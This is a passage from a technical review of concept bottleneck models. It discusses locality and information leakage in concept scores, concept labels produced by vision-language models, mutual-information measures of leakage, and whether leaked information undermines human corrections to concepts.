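Masking is closer to ordinary use. Raman and colleagues tested seven-layer bottleneck models and three newer designs: the concept embedding model, the label-free model, and a probabilistic model that represents uncertainty by giving each concept a range of possible vectors. They used the shapes, bird photographs and everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. The table shows the average change in a concept's score after hiding its own region and after hiding another concept's region.

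| Model | Shapes (own / other) | Birds (own / other) | Scenes (own / other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.144 / 0.095 |
| Concept embedding | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.020 |
| Probabilistic | 0.384 / 0.329 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.024 / 0.008 |
| Label-free | – | 0.053 / 0.052 | – |

For the birds, it made almost no difference which region the patch covered. The average changes in prediction are small partly because most attributes are absent from most birds, and hiding a wing that isn't red shouldn't change the prediction that it isn't red. But even large patches over the tail barely changed confident predictions about it. The models seem to infer the tail's colour from the rest of the bird. Training encourages this because the labels describe the species and stay the same when the tail is out of view.

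The masking results cast doubt on Raman and colleagues' advice to use the concept embedding and probabilistic models, which reduced locality leakage on the shapes from 1.00 to 0.72 and 0.64. On the shapes, the ordinary model responded almost only when the correct object was masked, while the two newer models responded nearly as much when other objects were masked. The probabilistic model had the best ratio on everyday scenes, but it hardly responded even when the patch hid the correct object.

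They also derived how accurate a detector can be without using its own concept at all. Suppose a model already knows several other concepts, which provide $s$ clues. Each clue applies to at least a share $\beta$ of images, and when it applies, it gives the wrong value for the missing concept at most a share $\alpha$ of the time. Some detector that uses only these clues then has an error of at most

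$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s .$$

If the clues occur independently, the second term is the chance that no clue applies. With ten clues that each apply to 30% of images and are wrong 5% of the time, the limit is $0.05 + 0.7^{10}$, or about 8%. The bird data have 112 attributes, so useful clues are probably easy to find.

Training on more of the available combinations of concepts again helped, making scores vary less between images with the same value for a concept. With half the combinations, this variation was 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for the photographs. Some of it may be harmless, because two red wings can look different. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on altered images did not bring locality leakage below about 0.5 to 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

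Sinha and Zhang describe attacks that exploit this sensitivity by changing an image so that a concept is added to or removed from the model's explanation while the predicted label stays the same. A doctor could then get the same diagnosis with a false reason for it. Researchers have proposed defences that smooth the concept scores, but none of the ten designs compared in the survey combines robustness with all the other listed properties.

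### Different examples, different concepts

The examples used to define a concept also affect which direction represents it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier twice, once with photographs from ADE20K and once with photographs from Pascal, another annotated collection. For each of 32 concepts, they calculated one concept activation vector from each collection. Each vector usually recognised the concept well in its own collection, but the average cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.08, so they were nearly perpendicular on average. For "rock", the similarity was slightly below zero.

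Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ too much. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images. But two nearly perpendicular vectors can rank images in a similar order if many units in the network carry the same information. Testing each vector on the other collection would show whether the two vectors detect different things.

The explanations of whole classes also changed with the dataset. The main concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20K, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. This is probably partly because the two datasets label different objects. The researchers advise choosing examples that resemble the network's training data, though they acknowledge few datasets have concept labels.

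Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. On a measure of how well a detector ranks images, the median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. This comparison favours the scenes, because the classifier had been trained on them while the concept detectors were simple linear models. In one explanation of "bathroom", all five main concepts, including "toilet" and "shower", were harder to recognise than a bathroom, so a detector for "toilet" might partly be recognising bathrooms. They suggest using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, which would exclude many of those in current use.

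### Labels from vision-language models

Many recent bottleneck models get their concept labels from vision-language models. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), Debole, Passerini and colleagues compared human or other reference labels with those from CLIP, Grounding DINO (which finds objects that match a phrase) and LLaVA (which answers questions about an image). The table gives precision and recall, averaged over concepts.

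| Source of labels | Computer-drawn shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The shapes are the easiest images for a person but had the worst labels. Debole and colleagues suggest that artificial images are too unlike the models' training data, since the models must have seen plenty of colours and shapes. All three sources are old or small by 2026 standards, so newer models would probably do better. Because the results differed so widely between datasets, it is still worth checking a sample of labels for each new task.

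A model trained on bad concept labels can still predict the final label well. On the shapes, one model trained with CLIP had an F1 score of 0.96 on the final label, close to the 0.99 of a model trained on correct concept labels. But its concept scores had an average AUC of 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the other model. AUC is the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it, so random scores would give 0.5. Mislabelling alone is unlikely to make detectors rank images backwards on average, so the exact figure may not be reliable.

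Another design in the study can supplement its training images with cut-outs of the regions that Grounding DINO finds, which encourages the detectors to ignore the background. Of the machine-labelled models, this design had the best concept scores for birds, where Grounding DINO was accurate, and the worst for faces, where Grounding DINO was not. Debole and colleagues propose taking the labelling model's confidence into account and asking people to label the concepts it handles badly.

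Human labels have errors too. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, crowd workers recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when they checked for eight, but only 57% when they checked for 32. If people label the difficult concepts, it is probably best to give them a few at a time.

### Concepts made of random letters

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether concept names matter by replacing them with random strings of letters in a common type of model that uses labels from vision-language models. The model still classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a smaller version of ImageNet, and did about as well with terms from Roman law.

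The explanation is simple algebra. In these models, the concept scores are a linear function of the network's activation $f(x)$, and the label scores are a linear function of the concept scores:

$$W_f\big(W_c f(x)\big) = (W_f W_c)\,f(x) = W f(x).$$

The two steps amount to one linear classifier. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and two meaningless concepts record the sum of its numbers, 4, and their difference, 2. Half of 4 + 2 is 3, the first number, so a label that depends on that number can be predicted just as well from the concepts. With enough different concepts, the label predictor can recover the information it needs almost regardless of which concepts were chosen.

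Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear layer before the concept scores so that the two steps can no longer be reduced to one, and they report that the choice of concepts then affects accuracy. This may not make the names meaningful, because the new layer learns to reproduce the vision-language model's similarity between each image and each name, and even similarities to nonsense words can carry information about the image.

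Their second remedy checks the list of concepts before training. It converts an image's similarities to the concept names into probabilities $p_j$ and calculates their entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$. The entropy is low if a few concepts stand out and high if all of them fit about equally well, as one would expect when comparing photographs with concepts from Roman law. This check can rule out an unsuitable list, but even with a low-entropy list, a "red wing" detector can still rely on the beak.

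### Datasets with known answers

Better tests of concept detectors require better data. *Measuring What Matters* reviews the ten datasets used most often in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020. All ten have at least one problem, such as noisy labels, missing values, subjective concepts or no clear practical use. The bird dataset, which appears in 72 of the papers, has all four. When a detector fails on such data, researchers often cannot tell whether the model or the labels caused the failure.

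The paper offers two artificial benchmarks instead. The first has 7,680 fictional robots of two types, with concepts such as a square head or pointy feet. Researchers choose how often each combination of body parts appears and which rule determines a robot's type. For example, they could give every square-headed robot pointy feet in training and separate the two features in the test, as with the wings and beaks. They can also leave out one kind of foot during training or lower the image resolution until a feature disappears.

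The second benchmark uses pictures of completed Sudoku boards. Each of its 27 concepts is whether a particular row, column or block contains every digit exactly once. Changing the handwriting or adding small candidate digits in the corners of cells doesn't affect whether the board is valid, so it shouldn't change the output of a detector for "row 5 is valid". Even if each detector is wrong only 1% of the time, independently of the others, the model will reject about 24% of valid boards ($1 - 0.99^{27}$).

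X-rays vary far more than the robot and Sudoku data, so success on those wouldn't show that a bone spur detector responds to bone spurs. Failure would be more informative, because label errors couldn't explain it unless the researchers had added them deliberately.

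## How can a concept score carry information about something else?

A detector's score can carry more than a yes or no, even when the detector responds only to the property it is named for and is always correct. Suppose a detector for whether parcels weigh more than 100 grams gives scores of 0.12, 0.62 and 0.95 to parcels of 80, 105 and 130 grams. With a cut-off of 0.5, all three answers are correct. If the label to predict is whether a parcel weighs more than 120 grams, the true concept cannot separate the second parcel from the third, because both weigh over 100 grams, but the score can. This is leakage, because the score carries information beyond the true value of its concept.

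The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear detector, whose logit is

$$z(x) = w^\top x + b = \lVert w\rVert\, d(x).$$

Here $d(x)$ is the signed distance from the input $x$ to the decision surface, the boundary where the detector switches from no to yes. It is negative on the "no" side. A hard score keeps only which side the input is on, while a soft score also keeps the distance. Distances from several detectors' boundaries can together locate an input, much as distances from a few landmarks locate a place on a map. In a deep network, the score is less closely tied to distance, but it still varies with more than which side the input is on.

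Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on artificial points with two features each. Every point had exactly one of three concepts, and the boundary between the two labels cut across the concepts. The table shows how well a network predicted the label from different inputs.

| Input to the label predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Soft scores, squashed between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
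| Soft scores, not squashed | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

The concept predictor picked the right concept only 87.0% of the time, but its scores before squashing were far more useful to the label predictor than the true concepts. Because a point can have only one of the three concepts, the three scores lay on a plane. That plane was a slightly distorted copy of the two original features, so the label predictor was working with nearly the original data.

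Margeloiu and colleagues had attributed leakage to joint training, which trains the concept predictor partly to improve label prediction. But this model used sequential training, so its concept predictor was trained without task labels. The experiment also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to whether the concepts matter, because squashing the scores lowered accuracy by more than six percentage points although the concepts and the task stayed the same. A tremor score could therefore predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors themselves did not.

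### Concepts with no bearing on the label

In a more extreme experiment, the task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is 4" and "is 5". Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, a label predictor given the true concept values could only guess and would be right half the time. When given the soft scores instead, the predictor was right 69% of the time.

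The scores kept some of the overall shape of the data. The score for "is 4" correlated at −0.72 with the first principal component, the direction in which the images vary most, and that component alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Distance from a boundary fits this case a little awkwardly as an explanation, because the detectors never saw a four or a five and so had no real boundary to learn. The leaked information was in the small variation left in scores that should all have been zero.

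The researchers then replaced meaningful concepts with random ones, using only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. For each concept, they gave every pixel a random weight and called the concept present if the weighted sum of the pixels fell below a random threshold. Each concept thus splits the space of images along a flat boundary, or hyperplane. They again predicted whether the digit was even.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft scores |
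|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network reached 99% from the pixels. Strictly speaking, only the gap between the two columns is leakage, because the hard column shows what the concepts' true values already reveal. The gap grows from 3 points to 14 as concepts are added, which fits the idea that more distances locate an image more precisely.

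However, the concepts are less random than they sound, because all the pixel weights lay between 0 and 1, which makes each total a rough measure of how much ink the digit contains. Zeros and sixes usually take more ink than ones and sevens, so this measure helps with the task. That probably explains why the hard values did so well and why they levelled off at 78%. A mix of positive and negative weights would have been a stricter test of the claim. Still, the result matches what Tapli and colleagues later found with concepts named after random strings of letters, and both are good reasons to distrust high accuracy as evidence for a set of concepts.

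### Smuggling in a missing concept

Joint training rewards leakage, especially when the concept set is incomplete. In the majority task, for example, the label is yes if at least two of three independent properties are present, but only two of the properties have concepts. The true values of those two allow 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.875.

In their appendix, Mahinpei and colleagues instead put the accuracy ceiling at about 83%, reasoning that two known concepts supply two thirds of the information and a guess supplies half of the rest. This is wrong because the known concepts settle only half of the cases. Mahinpei and colleagues themselves measured 75%.

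The jointly trained bottleneck model, which had only the same two concepts, reached an AUC of 0.999. With moderate or light penalties on concept errors ($\lambda$ of 0.1 or less), its accuracy was above 90%. The scores for those two concepts must have carried information about the third property. The invented code below shows how easily this can happen.

| First property | Third property | Score for the first concept |
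|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0.05 |
| Absent | Present | 0.25 |
| Present | Absent | 0.75 |
| Present | Present | 0.95 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, this score is always right about the first property. But it also reveals the third property, so a label predictor that also receives the second can get every label right. The concept loss rises a little, because 0.75 is a less confident yes than 0.95, but the label loss falls a lot.

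The researchers looked for such codes by measuring how well each score ranked inputs by the property that had no concept. The AUCs were 0.75 and 0.74, where a clean score would give 0.5. AUCs in this range are compatible with complete as well as partial leakage, since the invented code has an AUC of exactly 0.75 for the third property and reveals that property completely. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can understate what a flexible label predictor could extract.

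Supervising the complete set of three concepts reduced the problem, but each score still predicted the other two properties with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67, even though the properties were independent in the data.

Another idea is to give the model a spare, unlabelled score that might capture the missing concept. The spare score predicted the third property with an average AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and the researchers conclude that the two did not consistently align. But an unlabelled score has no preferred direction, and flipping its sign turns an AUC of 0 into an AUC of 1, so the two values are equally informative. If the ± is a standard deviation, most runs must have been far from 0.5, so the spare score probably did track the missing property in many of them. More tellingly, the two labelled scores still leaked information about the third property, predicting it with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

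### Uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other

When scores mix several concepts, one way to try to separate them is concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020. It removes the correlations between a layer's dimensions and rotates the layer so that chosen dimensions line up with chosen concepts.

Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to the digits 1 to 6, with the task of deciding whether a digit is less than 4. They aligned one dimension with "is 1" and another with "is 2", and left out "is 3". In the run they report, the model passed all three purity checks proposed by the method's inventors. Yet a small network given any single dimension of the layer could predict any of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy. If the six digits are equally common, always answering no would be right about 83% of the time, so the result is less extreme than it looks, but still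 clearly above that baseline.

One reason is that each dimension in this kind of image network is a grid of numbers, one for each position in the picture. The purity checks reduce the grid to a single number, whereas the rest of the model can use all of it. The other reason is that correlation detects only straight-line relationships. If $a$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $b = a^2$, the correlation between them is zero even though $a$ determines $b$.

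The leakage also distorted the explanation. "Is 1" and "is 2" matter equally for deciding whether a digit is below 4, but the final layer gave their dimensions weights of 0.874 and 0.056. Someone reading those weights would have concluded that "is 2" had little effect on the model's prediction.

### Measuring leakage in bits

Mutual information captures every kind of dependence, including the one between $a$ and $a^2$. It starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable in bits:

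$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a), \qquad I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A\mid B).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. $H(A\mid B)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $A$ once $B$ is known, and $I(A;B)$ is how much of the uncertainty about $A$ is removed by knowing $B$. $I(A;B)$ is zero only if $A$ and $B$ are independent. In the majority task, the label has an entropy of one bit. It agrees with any single property three quarters of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so one property provides 0.19 bits about the label. Two properties provide 0.5 bits, because they agree in half of the cases and so determine the label, while in the other half both labels are equally likely.

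A concept score $\hat c_j$ depends only on the input, so the information it contains splits neatly into two parts:

$$I(\hat c_j; x) = I(\hat c_j; c_j) + I(\hat c_j; x \mid c_j).$$

The first part is the information the score carries about its own concept. The second part, the leakage, is the information it gives about the input to someone who already knows the concept's true value. Leakage is hard to estimate for photographs because images have so many dimensions.

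Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, therefore measure two consequences of leakage that involve fewer numbers. Their concepts-task leakage score compares how much the learned score and the true concept reveal about the label $y$:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_j = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_j; y)}{H(y)} - \frac{I(c_j; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Their interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison for a pair of concepts. If $J(A;B) = I(A;B)\,/\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}$ is the information that two variables share, relative to their entropies, the score is

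$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big\{J(\hat c_i;\hat c_j) - J(c_i;c_j),\; 0\big\}.$$

Both lie between 0 and 1, and the researchers average them over all concepts or pairs. Subtracting the true values matters because some shared information is legitimate. Tumour grade and stage are related in real patients, so their scores should be related too, but not more closely than the grade and stage themselves.

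For the invented code in the majority task, the first score reveals two properties, which provide 0.5 bits about the label, while its true concept would provide only 0.19. Its concepts-task leakage is therefore 0.31. If the second score is clean, the average is 0.16 and the interconcept leakage is zero. So a value that seems small can be enough to raise accuracy from 75% to 100%. If both scores carried the third property in this way, they would share one bit out of two, and the interconcept leakage would be 0.5.

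Both measures stayed close to zero for models with hard scores, as they should. The older oracle impurity score, which is computed by training small networks to predict each concept from the scores of the others, was clearly positive even for these models. It also changed a lot when Parisini and colleagues repeated it on the same model. Concept accuracy can't replace the two measures, because two of their models had perfect accuracy on concepts and labels but clearly different amounts of leakage.

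### What makes leakage worse

Parisini and colleagues used these measures to test which training conditions increase leakage. Heavier penalties on concept errors reduced leakage, but only to a minimum that was higher when the scores were logits than when they were probabilities. Very heavy penalties could make leakage rise again or stop the model from learning the task.

Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons. One dataset is a version of the majority task in which the three underlying quantities have a correlation of 0.25. Two properties then agree about 58% of the time, so two true concepts should allow about 79% accuracy, and the researchers measured 78.6%. This close match is a useful check on the method, which gives 75% for independent properties.

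An overly simple label predictor can also cause leakage. A weighted sum cannot represent a rule such as "exactly one of two concepts is present", so joint training may change the concept scores until a weighted sum works. Making the rules more complicated while keeping a linear label predictor increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. But in the majority dataset, the formula for the supposedly non-linear label is a vote in which the third concept counts twice and three votes are needed. A linear predictor can represent that rule, so its low accuracy there (68.7%) must have some other cause. The evidence from the image datasets is more convincing.

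Concept embedding models can leak the most information because they represent each concept as a vector (16 numbers in these experiments), and training requires only that the vector predict its concept. Stronger concept supervision made each vector more informative about its own concept but also about the others, even in data chosen so that the concepts were nearly unrelated. In the robot images used in *Measuring What Matters*, 40% of the test robots had a type of foot that was missing from the concept list. A probe fitted to those robots' vectors could tell whether the foot was pointy or flat with 99% accuracy, while probes fitted to familiar robots were between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The vectors therefore contained information about the missing concept, but a model trained on familiar feet could not reliably extract it.

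### Information that goes around the scores

A low leakage score is reassuring only if the predicted label depends on the concept scores, and in an energy-based concept bottleneck model it may not. This kind of model learns how compatible images, concepts and labels are with one another. According to *Measuring What Matters*, it uses the same encoding of the image to detect the concepts and to predict the label, unless someone has corrected a concept. So even if the concept scores leak nothing and both leakage measures are near zero, the prediction could depend on parts of the image that no concept describes.

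In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) estimated how much information models' internal representations contain about properties outside the concept list, beyond what the true concepts provide. On computer-drawn shapes, the energy-based model's representation removed 47% of the uncertainty about the unlisted properties they treated as relevant to the task, compared with 46% for an ordinary network and 18% for a standard bottleneck model. On another dataset, the energy-based model kept slightly less of this information than the standard one.

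Leakage can also be spread across scores in a way that pairwise measures miss. Suppose one score encodes a hidden property that is unrelated to the label, and another encodes whether that property matches the label. Neither score alone reveals anything about the label, but together they determine it. If both label values are equally common, the two scores are also unrelated to each other.

*Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem with a simpler test, which replaces a model's soft scores with its own yes-or-no answers. This doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, so accuracy should barely change if it depends on the concepts themselves. Accuracy fell for models trained on automatically chosen or labelled concepts, which indicates that they had relied on the finer detail in the soft scores.

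### Hard scores and side channels

The most direct remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Such a hard score contains at most one bit, and if it is always correct, it carries no information beyond its concept, but its errors can still leak other information. A detector that is wrong 3% of the time, about the error rate for bird attributes, can carry up to 0.19 bits in the pattern of its errors. Across 112 attributes, that is up to 22 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than eight. In practice, hard models are safer than this suggests, because their label predictors usually train on true concept values and so never learn which errors go with which label.

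The usual complaint about hard models is their lower accuracy. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) attributes this to missing concepts and to detectors that predict each concept independently. For example, if an animal in a blurred image might have fur or scales, two independent detectors can predict both, although no animal in the data has both. The paper therefore uses an autoregressive design, which predicts concepts one after another and gives each detector the earlier predictions.

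For missing concepts, they add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts, 20 for a hospital task and 100 for birds. A small extra network learns to guess the unnamed concepts from the named ones. Users can therefore choose between a prediction that uses the side channel and one that relies on the named concepts alone. The extra network also makes it possible to estimate how complete the named concepts $c$ are:

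$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}.$$

In the majority task with two known concepts, this would be 0.5, because the concepts supply half a bit and the full input supplies one bit.

The table compares models without a side channel on two tasks with complete concept sets. The hospital task is to predict an early warning score from patients' vital signs, with concepts such as "severe fever". Concept accuracy here counts a case as correct only if every concept is right.

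| Model | Hospital (concepts / label) | Birds (concepts / label) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 38.7% / 45.9% | 48.1% / 72.8% |
| Soft, joint training, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 32.1% / 47.9% | 0.1% / 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% / 46.6% | 68.0% / 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% / 48.5% | 81.4% / 81.7% |

The second row clearly shows leakage. The model identified the right species for 82% of the birds but predicted the full list of attributes correctly for one bird in a thousand. The hard autoregressive model nearly matched its label accuracy and predicted the concepts far more accurately.

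But not all of that improvement comes from stopping leakage. The hard model and the independently trained soft model train their concept detectors on the same objective, and their concept accuracy is identical on the hospital data. The 20-point difference on birds therefore probably reflects longer training (150 passes through the data rather than 60). The attribute labels are also the same for every bird of a species, so a detector that receives the earlier answers as input can use them to identify the species and predict its remaining attributes. The similarity of the 81.4% and 81.7% figures suggests that this is roughly what happened.

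When Havasi and colleagues removed some of the concepts, the side channel restored the accuracy of the soft joint model, and switching it off returned the model to the accuracy of the named concepts alone. The extra information is still there, but it is now in the side channel, where users can measure it and leave it out. However, training is slower, by a factor of about 11 for the full design on the hospital data.

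### Training the scores to forget

Other researchers keep soft scores but penalise what shouldn't be in them. Almudévar and colleagues argue that bottleneck models were never really bottlenecks, because training requires each score to contain its concept and places no limit on what else it contains. Their minimal bottleneck adds a penalty on the leakage term $I(\hat c_j; x \mid c_j)$. For a yes-or-no concept with logit $z_j$, it reduces to

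$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big(z_j - t_j\big)^2, \qquad t_j = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{if the concept is present} \\ -3 & \text{if it is absent,} \end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ sets its strength. Two photographs of black wings with scores of 0.55 and 0.98 have logits of about 0.2 and 4, and the penalty pulls both towards 3. The difference that the label predictor might have used shrinks. Random noise added to every logit also drowns out small differences.

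The table compares a standard bottleneck with the strongest version of the penalty. Some properties matter to the task but are not on the concept list. "Hidden information" is the average share of uncertainty about these properties that the model's representation removes.

| Dataset | Hidden information (standard → minimal) | Label accuracy (standard → minimal) |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (controlled scenes) | 28.1% → 0.0% | 99.9% → 24.9% |
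| Shapes3D (computer-drawn shapes) | 18.1% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% → 17.6% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% → 2.4% | 77.6% → 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% → 0.7% | 91.1% → 88.7% |

The collapse in the first two rows is the right result, because the label there is the shape of an object and the concepts are other properties of the scene that carry little information about it. The standard models got every concept and almost every label right, so nearly all of their success at the task came from leakage. Two kinds of hard model had label accuracies of about 24% and 30%, which confirms that the concepts alone support only low accuracy.

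The remedy is much weaker for photographs. On CIFAR-10, most of the hidden information remained even under the strongest penalty, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is difficult for varied images. The measure can also mislead. With a weak penalty on Shapes3D, hidden information about the properties the researchers tracked fell to 2.5%, but label accuracy stayed at 100%, so the scores must still have carried the shape, which was the label.

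Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, use a broader penalty. If $Z$ is the representation from which the model computes its concepts $C$, training maximises

$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C).$$

The last term penalises all the information the concept scores contain about the input, including information about the true concepts, so the first term has to offset that part of the penalty. The minimal bottleneck does not penalise information about the true concepts. The middle term rewards concept scores for being informative about the label. Because it doesn't compare the scores with the true concepts, it could in principle reward leakage.

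The reported results are better than those of the minimal bottleneck. For soft, jointly trained models, label accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7% on birds and from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on aPY, a set of varied everyday photographs. On birds, the oracle impurity score fell from 4.7 to 2.0. The improvement held for most of the six model types tested, but was usually smaller.

It is less clear that the method works by reducing leakage. The impurity score is the one that Parisini and colleagues found unreliable, and the new results give further reason to doubt it. Independently trained hard models, which should hardly leak, scored 3.8, worse than the regularised soft models. Galliamov and colleagues also estimated the mutual information directly and found that the regularised models retained more information about the input than ordinary bottleneck models, although the penalty is meant to reduce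 it. They suggest that ordinary models compress indiscriminately and lose useful features. That may be right, and it would explain the gain in accuracy, but it would mean that the method mainly makes scores more informative rather than reducing leakage. Running the concepts-task measure on these models would help to settle the question.

None of these methods supplies a missing concept. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage to check the concept list, because a large gap between soft and hard accuracy indicates that the list needs work. They imagine a shop where customers buy acidic grapefruit and small apples. The concepts "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" don't help predict sales, since about half of each fruit sells, but their soft scores could still leak information about acidity or size. An expert who noticed the gap could refine the concepts to "acidic grapefruit" and "small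 apple", which predict sales perfectly even with hard scores.

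## Does leaked information make human corrections fail?

Few users will ever rewrite a model's list of concepts, but any user can correct a score. The argument that leakage spoils such corrections has four steps:

1. A concept score carries information beyond the true value of its concept.
2. The label predictor learns to use that extra information.
3. A correction overwrites the score with a plain "present" or "absent", which erases the extra information.
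4. The label predictor then lacks something it relied on, so its answer may get worse although the concept is now right.

*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) states the third step most directly, describing the leaked information as "necessarily destroyed" when an expert overwrites a score. The invented code for the majority task shows how this can happen. In that code, the score for the first concept is 0.75 if only the first property is present and 0.95 if the third, unlisted property is present too. When only the first property is present, the two concept scores are 0.75 and 0, and the model correctly answers no. A user then correctly confirms that the first property is present by setting its score to 1. The label predictor treats a score that high as a sign that the third property is also present, so the model wrongly changes its answer to yes.

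The third step doesn't apply to every design. Correcting a concept in a model with a side channel leaves the side channel unchanged, and correcting one in a concept embedding model replaces one vector with another that also comes from the image. These models can instead fail by predicting the label from the extra information and barely responding to corrections. The fourth step depends on how the model is trained. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, write that corrections can be expected to help only with independent training, in which the label predictor learns from true concept values.

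A model that responds strongly to corrections also responds strongly to mistaken ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compared a concept embedding model with LDCBM, which seems to bypass its concepts less. On the bird data, LDCBM gained more when given correct concept values and lost more when every value was wrong. The paper calls this responsiveness and warns against treating it as a direct measure of leakage.

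### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can ruin corrections but denies that it must. His argument starts from incomplete concept sets. To be accurate despite the gaps, a model needs the missing information to reach the label predictor some other way, and he counts that as leakage even if it travels through a side channel. He calls leakage benign if the representation $\hat C_i$ of each concept splits into a part $\bar C_i$ that a correction changes and a remainder $R_i$ that it leaves alone, and if two conditions hold. The first is sufficiency:

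$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

This means that the remainders together hold everything about the label that the image shows and the true concepts don't. The second is localisation:

$$I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where $-i$ means every concept except the $i$-th. The part that a correction changes should add as much information about the label as the true concept would add to the other true concepts. If a side channel held a second copy of the bone spur finding, the spur score would add almost nothing, and the condition would fail.

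The idea behind the localisation condition is sensible, but the formula doesn't quite capture it. Suppose a model of the majority task has two perfect concept scores and a side channel that carries exactly the third property. Sufficiency holds, because both sides of that condition equal 0.5 bits. But the first score adds 0.5 bits of information about the label to what the second score and the side channel provide, while the first concept adds only 0.31 bits to what the second concept provides. This model therefore misses the localisation condition by 0.19 bits, even though all its information is where it should be.

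### Training on corrected concepts

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for label errors that remain when every concept has its true value:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb E\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big].$$

Here $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the model's representation of $x$ after all the corrections, and $f$ is the label predictor. The label predictor gets practice with the kind of input that a user's corrections produce, and the remainder learns to supply what the true concepts lack. If corrections change only $\bar C$ and the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest possible loss for a given representation is

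$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

Training cannot change the first term, so it lowers the loss by putting more information about the label into $R$, which is what sufficiency requires. The proof assumes localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation follows because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from where the corrections put it is simpler than storing another copy elsewhere.

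He tested this on the bird data with only 22 of the 112 attributes. Before any corrections, an independently trained bottleneck model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with a side channel of 500 units and the new loss identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were about as accurate (an AUC of 0.937, against 0.939 for the independent model). Correcting concepts did not improve a side-channel model trained without the new loss, but several corrections made the model trained with it more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 concepts corrected. Leakage therefore does not always prevent useful corrections.

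The loss even made an ordinary network respond to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote 22 of its units with true concept values during training, but never trained the units to predict those values. Accuracy rose when he later supplied true values, although the units' own concept predictions had an AUC of only 0.81. A good response to corrections is therefore weak evidence that a model detects the concepts well by itself.

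*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) describes a model that learns how concept scores and side-channel values vary together. When a user corrects a concept, the model adjusts the side channel to match. On the same reduced bird task, it identified 68.2% of birds before corrections and more than 90% after all of them. But when the side channel had 500 units and training left out $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$, the loss on corrected concepts, corrections hardly affected accuracy, even with the adjustment. This loss therefore seems to matter more than the adjustment.

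These gains may overstate what a birdwatcher could achieve, because the species-wide attribute labels reveal much about the correct answer. In Marcou and colleagues' tests, a simple linear classifier given the 22 true values but no photograph was right 84.9% of the time.

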